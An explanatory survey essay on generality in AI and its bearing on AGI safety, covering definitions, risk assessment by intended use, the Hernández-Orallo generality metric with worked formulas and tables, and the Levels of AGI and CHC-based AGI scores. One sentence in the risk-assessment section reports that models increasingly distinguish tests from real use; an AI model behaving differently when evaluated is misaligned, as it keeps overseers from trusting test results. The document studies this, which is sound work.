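# Generality and the Safety of Artificial General Intelligence

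## What generality is and why it matters for risk

Generality, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the degree to which a system performs competently across many kinds of task. A narrow system does one task or a few closely related ones. A general-purpose system can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of distinct tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, although definitions differ on which tasks, which people and how much independence the system must have. Generality matters for safety because making a product safe ordinarily depends on knowing what the product is for.

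### Narrow and general systems

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the classic narrow system. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. AlphaFold is a more recent example. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, but it cannot play chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts it as superhuman because it predicts protein shapes more accurately than the most capable scientists.

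Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gain their broad abilities from training that also begins with a single task, predicting the next word in a passage of text. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that this task is special. Doing it well requires knowing grammar and a good deal about the world, and a model with that knowledge can translate a letter, explain a contract or write a computer program, though nobody wrote separate software for any of these tasks.

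The line between narrow and general systems is blurry. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists AlphaFold 3, a later version of the protein predictor, as general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt such models to other jobs, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing small ring-shaped ones. A biologist might well call all of that one kind of task. How narrow a system looks depends on how finely one divides the tasks, so it makes more sense to speak of degrees of generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses a scale from 0 to 5. A system at level 1 masters a single game, one at level 2 handles a closely related set of tasks, and one at level 3 handles several domains that require different cognitive abilities. A system at level 4 handles most human cognitive domains, and one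 at level 5 handles all of them.

### Four quantities that can come apart

Generality is how completely a system's competence covers the range of tasks. Arguments about AGI tend to confuse it with capability, autonomy and controllability. Capability is the difficulty of the tasks a system can solve. Autonomy is how far a system acts toward a goal without human direction. Controllability is how well people can direct, limit, correct or stop a system.

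A system's capability and generality can differ widely. Pocket calculators, as Musser notes, are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Autonomy is also distinct from generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate each on a scale from 0 to 5. The Go program AlphaGo and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet (equipped with software tools) both score 3 for autonomy, but AlphaGo scores 1 for generality and Claude scores 3. A Waymo driverless car scores higher than either for autonomy, at 4, but only 2 for generality.

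The table gives one example for each combination of high and low capability, generality and autonomy. The placements are rough, and "low" for an old chatbot means low by 2026 standards. GPT-6 Astra is a language model that OpenAI released in September 2026.

| Capability | Generality | Autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | GPT-6 Astra carrying out a long computer task by itself |
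| High | High | Low | GPT-6 Astra answering one question at a time |
| High | Low | High | A Waymo car |
| High | Low | Low | AlphaFold |
| Low | High | High | A bare trial-and-error learner, which improves a little in almost any setting |
| Low | High | Low | ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot from 2022 |
| Low | Low | High | A thermostat |
| Low | Low | Low | A spelling checker |

The system in each row can be controllable or not, which makes sixteen combinations. A thermostat, for example, may or may not have a manual override. A company that runs a language model on its own computers can withdraw it immediately. If the company instead publishes the weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, anyone can keep a copy. That copy is as capable, general and autonomous as the company's own. But nobody can recall it, and its safeguards are easier to remove, as Bengio and colleagues observe.

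Autonomy and controllability are the easiest pair to confuse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that a system gains autonomy only as outside direction and oversight become weaker or less frequent, and that full autonomy entails a loss of control. This is right about the oversight people actually exercise, but less clearly right about the oversight they could exercise, since a car that drives itself all day may still pull over as soon as someone orders it to. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* lists what the possibility of oversight depends on. The list includes whether the operator can halt the system, modify it or change its goals while it is running, and whether it fails safely in an emergency stop. It also includes whether the system cooperates with an intervention that conflicts with the goal it is pursuing, which a thermostat does trivially because it has no means of doing otherwise.

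### Safety assessment by intended use

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is a possible source of harm, from a risk, which combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes their work as a loop in which they evaluate a product's risks, choose measures to reduce them, sometimes alter the product, and evaluate again before deciding whether to release it. They assume throughout that the people involved will make mistakes.

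The maker of a program that translates instruction manuals from German into English can begin a risk assessment by stating that use. The maker then lists hazards, such as a lost "not" in a warning or a wrong voltage. The list should also cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as a customer translating the leaflet from a box of medicine. European lawmakers used that term in draft rules that *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) discusses. The maker then runs the program on a few thousand real manuals, counts the dangerous errors, perhaps adds a human check on every warning, and tests again. The results are a useful guide to the program's safety because the test manuals resemble the ones customers will translate.

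The risks of a general-purpose model are hard to assess from the first step, because a description such as "writes text and code and operates a computer" covers what the model can do but not what people will do with it. Without a stated use, the list of hazards has no natural end, and testers have no known set of conditions from which to draw a fair sample. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly notes that harm depends heavily on how and where people use a system, and that they often use it in ways nobody anticipated, so any measurement of risk involves guessing at their behaviour. Breadth also affects how widely a failure can spread. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that a specialised system may do serious damage in its own field but is unlikely to cause trouble across many sectors at once, as a general one might.

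One response is to assess the underlying model before anyone knows all the products it will go into. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* recommends doing this across a wide range of potential uses and misuses, partly because problems cost less to fix early. This is a sensible second best, but Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system is in practice, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

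The ordinary procedure can still be used for a particular product built on a general model. A hospital that uses such a model only to summarise referral letters can state that use, list the hazards and test the model on letters. Its assessment holds as long as the model does nothing else, but the model keeps all its other abilities while it summarises.

### From McCarthy to the Cambridge project

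AI researchers first raised generality as an engineering problem. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, chose it as the subject of his Turing Award lecture in 1971 but could not get his thoughts into satisfactory written form. He wrote the surviving text, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, only in 1986, and reported there that the problem was "almost as unsolved as ever". Programmers often had to rewrite a program completely after a small addition to the idea behind it, and nobody knew how to build a store of common-sense knowledge that any program could draw on. One of his examples is MYCIN, a medical program that inferred which bacterium was making a patient ill. It had many rules linking symptoms and laboratory results to bacteria, but no way to express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow in the body. McCarthy was worried that such programs were brittle and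 hard to extend. He did not discuss whether a more general program would be more dangerous.

Legg and Hutter made generality central to intelligence, which they defined as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They drew on psychologists' definitions, which had three elements in common: an individual, an environment that the individual does not fully know, and success at some goal. In their definition, an environment is any problem, game or situation that gives the agent observations and rewards in return for its actions. The formal version scores an agent by adding up its performance over all environments that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments given more weight.

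Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it does extremely well in one complicated environment and fails in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. The learner repeats the best action nine times in ten and otherwise tries a random one. It would lose badly to Kasparov at chess, but it ranks above Deep Blue because it can learn simple regularities in almost any environment. That ranking seems right for a definition of general intelligence. For studying risk, the measure has a drawback: it combines how well an agent performs and how widely it performs into one number, so two very different agents can get the same score.

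A project at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) set out to distinguish generality from performance. José Hernández-Orallo and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led it, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technology. The project's description, *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, treats generality as a dimension that complements performance and uses it to organise a map of AGI risk. It contrasts a translation system with a versatile home assistant that takes on more and more daily tasks, and asks whether the assistant's breadth makes it riskier. If so, it might be safer to build a broad system with limited capability, or a more capable system with limited breadth. The description also proposes thinking about progress as growth in breadth, whereas much of the earlier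 debate had imagined a single explosion in performance.

### The state of AI in late 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that in his personal view AGI had been reached, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that it had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between moves. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger internal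 model generated the proof and that Astra then helped to formalise and check it.

### The objection that AGI is ill-defined

Neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition or a test, and the AGI Society points out that no generally accepted test exists. Many critics think the term cannot be fixed. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) traces the disagreement to values. OpenAI's charter reserves the term for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and so ranks paid work above other kinds. Some definitions require a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, while others leave out physical tasks. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that the vagueness benefits companies, which use the term to attract investment and avoid accountability. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) makes a similar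 complaint about "super intelligence", the name that President Trump proposed for frontier AI at the United Nations in September 2026.

Some evidence suggests that the vagueness of the term "AGI" harms policy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes wargames held in 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. It also warns that dangerous abilities, such as in hacking or biology, may arrive before AGI on any definition. If they do, a government that waits for AGI before acting will act too late. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that a company's announcement of AGI would give policymakers nothing to act on. *The term AGI is almost useless* (Toner, 2026) proposes replacing the term with specific milestones, such as the full automation of AI research.

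*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) raises a more technical objection, using the "no free lunch" theorem to argue that a truly general intelligence cannot exist. Roughly, the theorem shows that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged equally over all possible problems. This refutes a claim of competence at literally everything, but it does not apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, which weights problems unequally, and it has little bearing on competence across the tasks people care about.

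Most of these objections are good ones against treating AGI as a threshold, but they are much weaker against treating generality as a matter of degree. One can ask how broad a system is, and whether breadth makes it harder to keep safe, without deciding whether it is an AGI. The point from Blili-Hamelin and colleagues still applies, because any measure of breadth needs a list of tasks, and somebody has to choose the list.

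The OpenAI charter's definition of AGI also includes high autonomy and high capability, so a system that meets it is likely to look dangerous however much its generality contributes. This leaves open whether more generality itself adds risk, and if so how, or whether it only occurs alongside the capability and autonomy that cause the harm.

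## Measuring generality by task difficulty

Legg and Hutter's measure combines how well and how widely an agent performs into a single number. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021), by the two leaders of the Cambridge project and three colleagues, aims to measure the two separately. Because every real agent has limited resources and must fail at something, the paper does not require a general agent to succeed at everything. It defines an agent as fully general if it solves all the tasks up to some level of difficulty, wherever that level lies. By this definition, a weak agent can be much more general than a highly capable one.

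*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) illustrates the idea with a pocket calculator. Nobody would think a calculator very general if it could multiply only even numbers. An ordinary calculator also fails at many multiplications, but only when the numbers are too long for it, so people still think of it as general for multiplication.

### The agent characteristic curve

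To use this definition, a tester needs a set of tasks, a numerical difficulty h for each task, and the agent's results. The tester calculates the agent's average success at each difficulty, ψ(h), which runs from 0 to 1. A plot of ψ(h) against h is called the agent characteristic curve. Psychologists draw similar curves for people who take tests. Burden and Hernandez Orallo use agent characteristic curves to model risk in a simulated grid world in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*.

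A task's difficulty, h, can come from the task itself, such as the size of a maze or the number of smells a rat has to remember. It can also come from other agents' results, so that a task counts as hard if most of them fail it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer difficulties that come from the task. They also want the tasks to range from trivial to hopeless, so that every agent's curve starts near 1 and ends near 0. Designers of ordinary tests usually leave out both extremes, because questions that everybody or nobody can answer don't help them compare test-takers.

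Item response theory, the standard statistical treatment of test results, usually assumes that success falls smoothly as difficulty rises. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues assume no particular shape for the curve. Real curves can be very irregular. For example, one program that completes letter series has a sawtooth curve.

### From the curve to a generality score

Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve:

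Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

An agent's capability is the area under the curve of its success rate against difficulty, so an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 4 and nothing beyond has a capability of 4. Capability can differ from the average score because a test may have fifty easy questions and five hard ones, while the area gives equal weight to every part of the difficulty scale.

The first moment, M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh, weights each success by its difficulty. Dividing M by Ψ gives H, the mean difficulty of the tasks that the agent solves.

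H has a lowest possible value for any given capability. An agent that puts all its successes at the easy end solves everything from 0 to Ψ, so its mean difficulty is Ψ/2. Since no success rate can exceed 1, an agent that misses some easy tasks can reach the same capability only by solving harder ones, and this raises H. The quantity 2H − Ψ is therefore zero for an agent with no gaps and positive for any other. Spread and generality follow from it:

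S = √(Ψ(2H − Ψ)) = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality = 1/S

Multiplying by Ψ before taking the root means that an agent can become more capable without becoming more or less general. If its whole curve moves to the right, and it solves all the tasks to the left of the old curve, its capability rises and its spread stays the same.

The agents in this table all have a capability of 4 on a scale from 0 to 8.

| Agent | M | H | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
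|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 4 and nothing beyond | 8 | 2 | 0 | infinite |
| Success falls steadily from 1 at difficulty 0 to 0 at difficulty 8 | 10.67 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 0.43 |
| Succeeds half the time at every difficulty | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Solves only the tasks harder than 4 | 24 | 6 | 5.66 | 0.18 |

For the agent that succeeds half the time, M is ½ × 8²/2 = 16, H is 16/4 = 4, and S is √(4 × (8 − 4)) = 4. For the agent that solves only hard tasks, the successes are spread evenly over difficulties from 4 to 8, so H is 6 and S is √(4 × (12 − 4)) ≈ 5.66. On a test with equally many tasks at each difficulty, all four agents would score 50%.

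Infinite scores are awkward to average, and raw scores from different difficulty scales are not comparable, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalised generality, γ. It is 1 for an agent with a clean cut-off, 0 for an agent whose success does not depend on difficulty, and −1 for one that solves only the hardest tasks. To calculate γ on a scale that ends at q, one divides S² by Ψ(q − Ψ) and subtracts 1, then takes the square root of the result's absolute value and gives it the opposite sign to the result. The published formula has a plain square root, which is undefined for any agent with a positive γ. The agent whose success falls steadily has a γ of 0.82.

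### Why a steep drop means more generality

Each agent can be thought of as having a limit that varies from task to task, and it succeeds when the limit is above the task's difficulty. Hernández-Orallo's note *I.G* (2018), which gave the same formulas three years earlier, proves that if the limit follows a normal distribution, the spread equals its standard deviation. The same is true for any curve that never rises. A steep drop means the limit hardly varies, so difficulty alone determines what the agent can do. When the slope is gentle, the agent solves one task and fails another of the same difficulty, so something other than difficulty must affect whether it succeeds.

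An agent may fail easy tasks because it lacks an ability or because it is inconsistent. In his note, Hernández-Orallo tries to rule out inconsistency by counting a task as accomplished only if the agent's expected success on it passes a threshold, such as 70%. The 2021 definition uses average performance directly, so a person who makes careless slips on easy questions looks less general, just like someone who cannot do a certain kind of easy question at all.

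If a fully general agent solves a task, it also solves every easier one. Its curve is 1 up to Ψ and 0 beyond, so any task it solves lies below Ψ, as do all easier tasks. If two agents are fully general, the more capable one solves everything the other solves. Neither rule holds for the agent that solves only tasks harder than 4. A tester who saw it succeed at difficulty 7 would wrongly expect it to succeed at difficulty 2. Large language models also fail at some tasks that are much easier than others they solve.

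Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that general agents are more predictable, provided that one knows how hard each task is. This is compatible with the trouble that safety assessors have with general-purpose models, which comes from not knowing what people will ask a model to do. If the model were fully general in the 2021 sense, an assessor who knew the difficulty of a new request could tell whether the model would manage it, but not whether it would do so harmlessly.

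Limited resources may also favour generality. If harder tasks take more resources to solve, and tasks of every difficulty are equally common and equally rewarded, an agent with limited resources succeeds most often by covering the easy tasks first. The argument fails where a few hard tasks bring large rewards, which is often why companies build specialised software. Hernández-Orallo also calculates how much memory a general agent would need if it stored a separate solution for every problem. If difficulty is the length of the shortest solution in bits, there are about 2^h solutions of difficulty h. Storing them all up to difficulty 4 takes at least 98 bits, but storing them up to difficulty 20 takes about 40 million. An agent that works out solutions as it needs them avoids this storage, but it needs data and time to learn.

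### A different formula from 2018

Between the note and the 2021 paper, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo tried another formula. They measured how much an agent's scores varied among tasks of the same difficulty, added up these variances over all difficulties, and took the inverse of the total. An agent with a clean cut-off gets an infinite score because its results never vary within a difficulty level. However, the agent that solves only the tasks harder than 4 also gets an infinite score, for the same reason. The 2021 formula avoids this mistake because it considers where on the scale the successes lie.

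Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo applied their indicators to published results for about 40 techniques on Atari games and to 23 programs from a 2015 video game competition. The correlation between ability and generality was −0.16 for the Atari games and −0.03 for the competition. They found it reassuring that progress on these benchmarks did not seem to come from giving up generality.

### Tests on people, animals and machines

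The 2021 paper applies its formulas to a much more varied collection of results. The table gives the average γ for each test and the correlation between γ and capability.

| Test | Subjects | Source of difficulty | Average γ | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Tasks | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Tasks | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | Tasks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
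| Memory for smells | 10 rats | Tasks | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Iris flowers, by similarity to other species | 419 classifiers | Tasks | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Iris flowers, by depth in a decision tree | 419 classifiers | Tasks | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| World computer chess, 2005 | 12 programs | Results | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Atari games, against a human reference | 23 AI systems | Results | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| Atari games, by rank | 23 AI systems and a human reference | Results | 0.83 | −0.17 |
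| Video game competition | 23 AI systems | Results | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Physical puzzles | 53 orangutans | Results | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate test battery | People, chimpanzees, orangutans | Results | 0.91 | 0.14 |

The table omits the 2015 chess tournament because its published figures look wrong. They are identical to those for the letter series, and they make the 2015 programs less general than the 2005 ones, whereas the paper elsewhere describes the 2015 programs as more general.

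In the maze test, people had to find the route through a lattice that collected the most yellow dots. They attempted 23 mazes, whose difficulty depended on features such as size, density of dots and number of steps. About 13% of participants had a γ below zero, meaning they did worse on the easier mazes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that some of these people followed a strategy that works only for certain mazes, such as keeping to the middle. Capability and generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03).

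The letter series give the clearest example of high capability with modest generality. The difficulty of a series depended on the length and running time of the shortest program that could produce it. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions reached capabilities between 11 and 12, but they were less general than most of the people tested. They solved some hard series that fit the patterns they were built for and missed simple series that didn't. Programs that always gave the same letter scored low on both capability and generality, except that the one that always answered "a" looked fairly general because "a" was the answer to a few easy problems. The test had so few items that a coincidence like this could change a score a great deal.

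In the object recognition test, 1,472 people, five macaques and six neural networks saw a distorted picture and then chose which of two objects it had shown. People were both the most capable and the most general. The people and the macaques always scored above 60% on the easiest images, but none of the networks did. The correlation of 0.92 between capability and generality is by far the strongest in the table, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the test's design may have produced it. The range of difficulties was small, so a highly capable group's scores had room only for a sharp drop at the difficult end.

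The rats had to pick out a new smell from those they had already met, with up to 72 smells in a session. Researchers often score this task by the number of correct answers before the first mistake, which assumes that a rat performs perfectly until its memory is full. Most rats had nearly flat curves, making mistakes early and still succeeding late, which casts doubt on the idea of a fixed memory capacity.

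The psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he explained this by a general factor, a single statistical dimension behind many scores. He also found that the factor accounted for less of the variation among more able people. If generality in the 2021 sense behaved similarly, γ should fall as capability rises. It fell noticeably in only one of the tests, with one of the two ways of measuring difficulty for the iris flowers. This does not refute Spearman's finding, because his factor describes a whole population and γ describes one individual.

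This evidence suggests that capability and generality are separate quantities, at least within a single battery of tasks. The comparison between species and machines is less certain. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that people tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time, but in one of their examples simple trial-and-error learners were more general than people of similar capability. None of the AI systems in the table is a large language model, so the figures are little evidence about the systems of 2026.

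### Generality as the basis of evaluation

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers should evaluate language models for generality rather than intelligence. It shows that models with high scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, do not reliably do well on practical tests such as question answering, or when people vote for the answers they prefer. In the paper's view, intelligence testing assumes that a system should handle many tasks, that a fixed set of tasks can represent the rest, and that intelligence is a real property inside the system that explains its scores. The paper argues that evaluation needs only the first assumption.

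Dhar and colleagues illustrate this with a story about engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One tunes the robot for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. Another looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three games and cannot find one that fits. A third optimises performance across all the games and succeeds. The story shows that an engineer can aim for breadth without the other two assumptions, but they chose the outcome, so it is not evidence that this approach works better.

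Their argument from averages is stronger. Two systems can have the same average score even if one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. An evaluator cannot tell from the average which system is which, or how either will do when the mixture of tasks changes, so the evaluator has to look at the shape of the characteristic curve. This is convincing, but it does not show that generality is sufficient on its own. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and another that solves everything up to 7 are both infinitely general, but most users would care about the difference. Dhar and colleagues also begin by defining generality as average performance over all tasks, which is the kind of measure their argument rules out.

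The formula they go on to give is not the 2021 one, although they credit it to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues:

S² = ∫ (h − H)² ψ(h) dh

This integral measures how far an agent's successes lie from their own mean difficulty, whereas the 2021 formula measures how far they are from being concentrated on the easiest tasks. For an agent that solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond, H is Ψ/2 and the integral is Ψ³/12. Such an agent should have a spread of zero, but the integral grows with capability, so the agent scores as less general the more it can do.

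| Agent, on a scale from 0 to 8 | Generality, 2021 formula | Generality, 2025 formula |
|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 2 | infinite | 1.22 |
| Solves everything up to 4 | infinite | 0.43 |
| Solves everything up to 8 | infinite | 0.15 |
| Succeeds half the time at every difficulty | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Solves only the tasks harder than 4 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Solves only the tasks between 7 and 8 | 0.27 | 3.46 |

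The 2025 formula ranks an agent that solves every task on the scale as less general than one that fails half of them, and it ranks the narrowest specialist in the table as the most general. Dividing by Ψ would turn the integral into an ordinary variance but would not fix the problem, because the clean cut-off would still get Ψ²/12. This error does not undermine the case for looking at the whole curve, but the 2021 formula is the one to use for calculating generality.

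### Dependence on the difficulty scale

The most serious weakness of the 2021 metric is that its results depend on how the tester measures difficulty. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges in his note that replacing a difficulty scale with its logarithm changes the area under the curve, even though the tasks stay in the same order. It can also change which of two agents ranks as more general.

The scale used to measure difficulty can change which of two agents is more general. Suppose difficulty is the number of steps in a task. Agent A solves every task up to 2 steps, half the tasks between 2 and 8, and nothing longer. Agent B solves every task up to 8 steps, half the tasks between 8 and 16, and nothing longer. A has a spread of 3 and B has a spread of 4, so A is more general. If the tester counts doublings instead, 2, 8 and 16 steps become 1, 3 and 4. A then has a spread of 1 and B has a spread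 of 0.5, so B is more general. Only an agent that solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it keeps the same score on every scale.

The iris classifiers show the same problem in real data. These 419 programs sorted 150 flowers into three species by their petal and sepal measurements. When a flower counted as hard because the flowers most like it belonged to other species, the most general program was a kind of decision tree, and generality fell as capability rose. Rating the same flowers by how many questions a decision tree needed to classify them made a support vector machine the most general of the same programs, and the correlation between generality and capability became slightly positive.

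Hernández-Orallo replies that some scales make more sense than others, especially those that measure the resources a solution needs. In theory, one can define difficulty as the length of the shortest program that solves a task, perhaps with an allowance for its running time. Using a different programming language then changes the length by at most a fixed amount, however hard the task is. The choice of language therefore matters little for very capable systems, but he accepts that the fixed amount can be a large part of the scale for weak ones. Calculating such difficulties also takes a lot of computing power for something like a video game, so Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo estimated theirs from the results of the AI systems they were testing.

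Estimating difficulty from results makes the metric depend on other agents again, which it was meant to avoid. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that the population of AI systems is small and changes constantly, so difficulties estimated from it may shift too often to be useful. The method also risks circularity, because if a task is defined as hard when most agents fail it, most agents will appear to do worse on hard tasks. In the table of experiments, the average γ is between 0.73 and 0.91 where difficulty was estimated from results, and as low as 0.28 where it was derived from the tasks. The tests differ in many other ways, but we would expect this pattern if estimating difficulty from results inflated the scores.

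Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, described what a question demands at each level from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. The language model GPT-4o then used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions, and its ratings agreed well with those of a panel of five people. A question's levels do not change when new AI systems appear. The spacing of each scale is still a matter of judgement, because people had to decide what separates level 3 from level 4.

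### What the score leaves out

The metric also does not show which kinds of task an agent can do. An agent that solves every verbal task and no spatial ones can have the same curve as an agent whose failures are scattered at random over both. If each solves half the tasks at every difficulty, both have a generality of 0.25. A battery that covers only one kind of task can even make a specialist look general. The programs at the 2005 chess championship had an average γ of 0.73, but their "tasks" were their opponents, so the score means that they usually beat the weaker programs and lost to the stronger ones.

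Hernández-Orallo and colleagues leave the division of tasks into kinds for later. Their metric can show that an agent has gaps before anyone has made that division. In their example, two agents have the same average score on six tasks of four items each. The first does moderately well on all six tasks and the second fails two completely, so the first looks more general. When the items are sorted by difficulty, the second looks more general. The first misses items at every level of difficulty because it can do nothing in one of the four domains that appear across the tasks, while the second is reliable on easy items and fails mainly on hard ones.

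This is a good defence as long as the test includes the neglected domain. If the battery has no spatial tasks, an agent that cannot do them is not penalised. As a remedy in principle, Hernández-Orallo suggests drawing possible solutions at random at each difficulty and then building tasks that require them. In practice, most testers use the benchmarks they have and still choose the tasks themselves.

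Other measures are based on the kinds of task an agent can do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure agents, notes that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five levels of generality depend on the number and diversity of the tasks an agent masters. This scale distinguishes a chess program from a chatbot, which the 2021 metric may not do, but it would not show that the chatbot fails easy tasks within a domain it has supposedly mastered.

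Zhou and colleagues keep the characteristic curve but draw a separate one for each of their 18 scales, using only the questions for which the demand on that scale is at least as high as on any other. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a language model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 on the scale for knowledge of natural science. If a tester repeated the hardest of those questions 500 times, the model's average score would fall from 62% to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3. The resulting profile of 18 abilities shows where a model is strong and weak, but somebody still has to decide how to combine them into a judgement of how general the model is.

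## Measuring breadth across abilities

The shape of an agent's difficulty curve shows whether the agent has gaps, but not where they are. To find them, a tester has to divide ability into domains and choose a standard for each. A single verdict on how general the agent is also requires a way to combine the results. The best-known measures differ in these choices, and the verdict depends heavily on them.

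### Levels of performance and generality

Sohl-Dickstein, Dafoe and colleagues at Google DeepMind made an influential early attempt to measure breadth in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), which rated performance and generality separately. An "emerging" system performs about as well as an unskilled person. A "competent" one matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo is a virtuoso narrow system, and the chatbots of 2024 were emerging AGI. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* reports that the framework's 2025 update still rated the best models "emerging".

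The comparison with skilled adults makes this scale demanding. Todd points out that employers look for someone who specialises in the job rather than hiring at random. A model could be better than most people at translation, bookkeeping and contract law and still not be competent at any of them, because translators, bookkeepers and lawyers set the standard.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality is a matter of degree and that two categories are too few for forecasting a system's effects, so their own scale has five levels. This is a fair criticism of the DeepMind framework's labels, but less so of its definition of generality, which is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. That range can vary by degree.

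That definition also shows that a rating of generality means little without a standard of performance, which the five-level scale leaves out. The same chatbot may be general by the standard of an unskilled person but narrow by the standard of an expert. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask only that an agent "master" a task or "operate successfully" in a domain, and they put both ChatGPT-3.5 and the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet at level 3.

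### Ten domains from human psychology

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) replaced such broad levels with a percentage. They count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They score it in ten domains, each worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100% means AGI. The domains come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists based on over a century of test results by finding which scores tend to rise and fall together.

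| Domain | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, clear prose | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, planning, unstated rules | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Updating a list, following a long video | 2 | 4 |
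| Long-term memory storage | Retaining a user's corrections | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spotting what is wrong in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading rate, reaction time | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Researchers call a profile like GPT-5's jagged because it scores very high on some abilities and very low on others. The model got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

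There seem to be no published totals for later models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the 2025 scores. That may be because the framework is a list of abilities with example tasks, not a dataset that a computer can run. People judge each ability by hand, using the best tests they can find. This makes the measure harder to game than a fixed set of questions, but two careful testers could reach different totals.

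The choice of domains is open to question. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier listed 16 broad human abilities, including smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the physical ones because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. This is reasonable, but it affects the result. If they had included an eleventh domain for movement, GPT-5 would presumably have scored zero in it, and its total would have been 52%.

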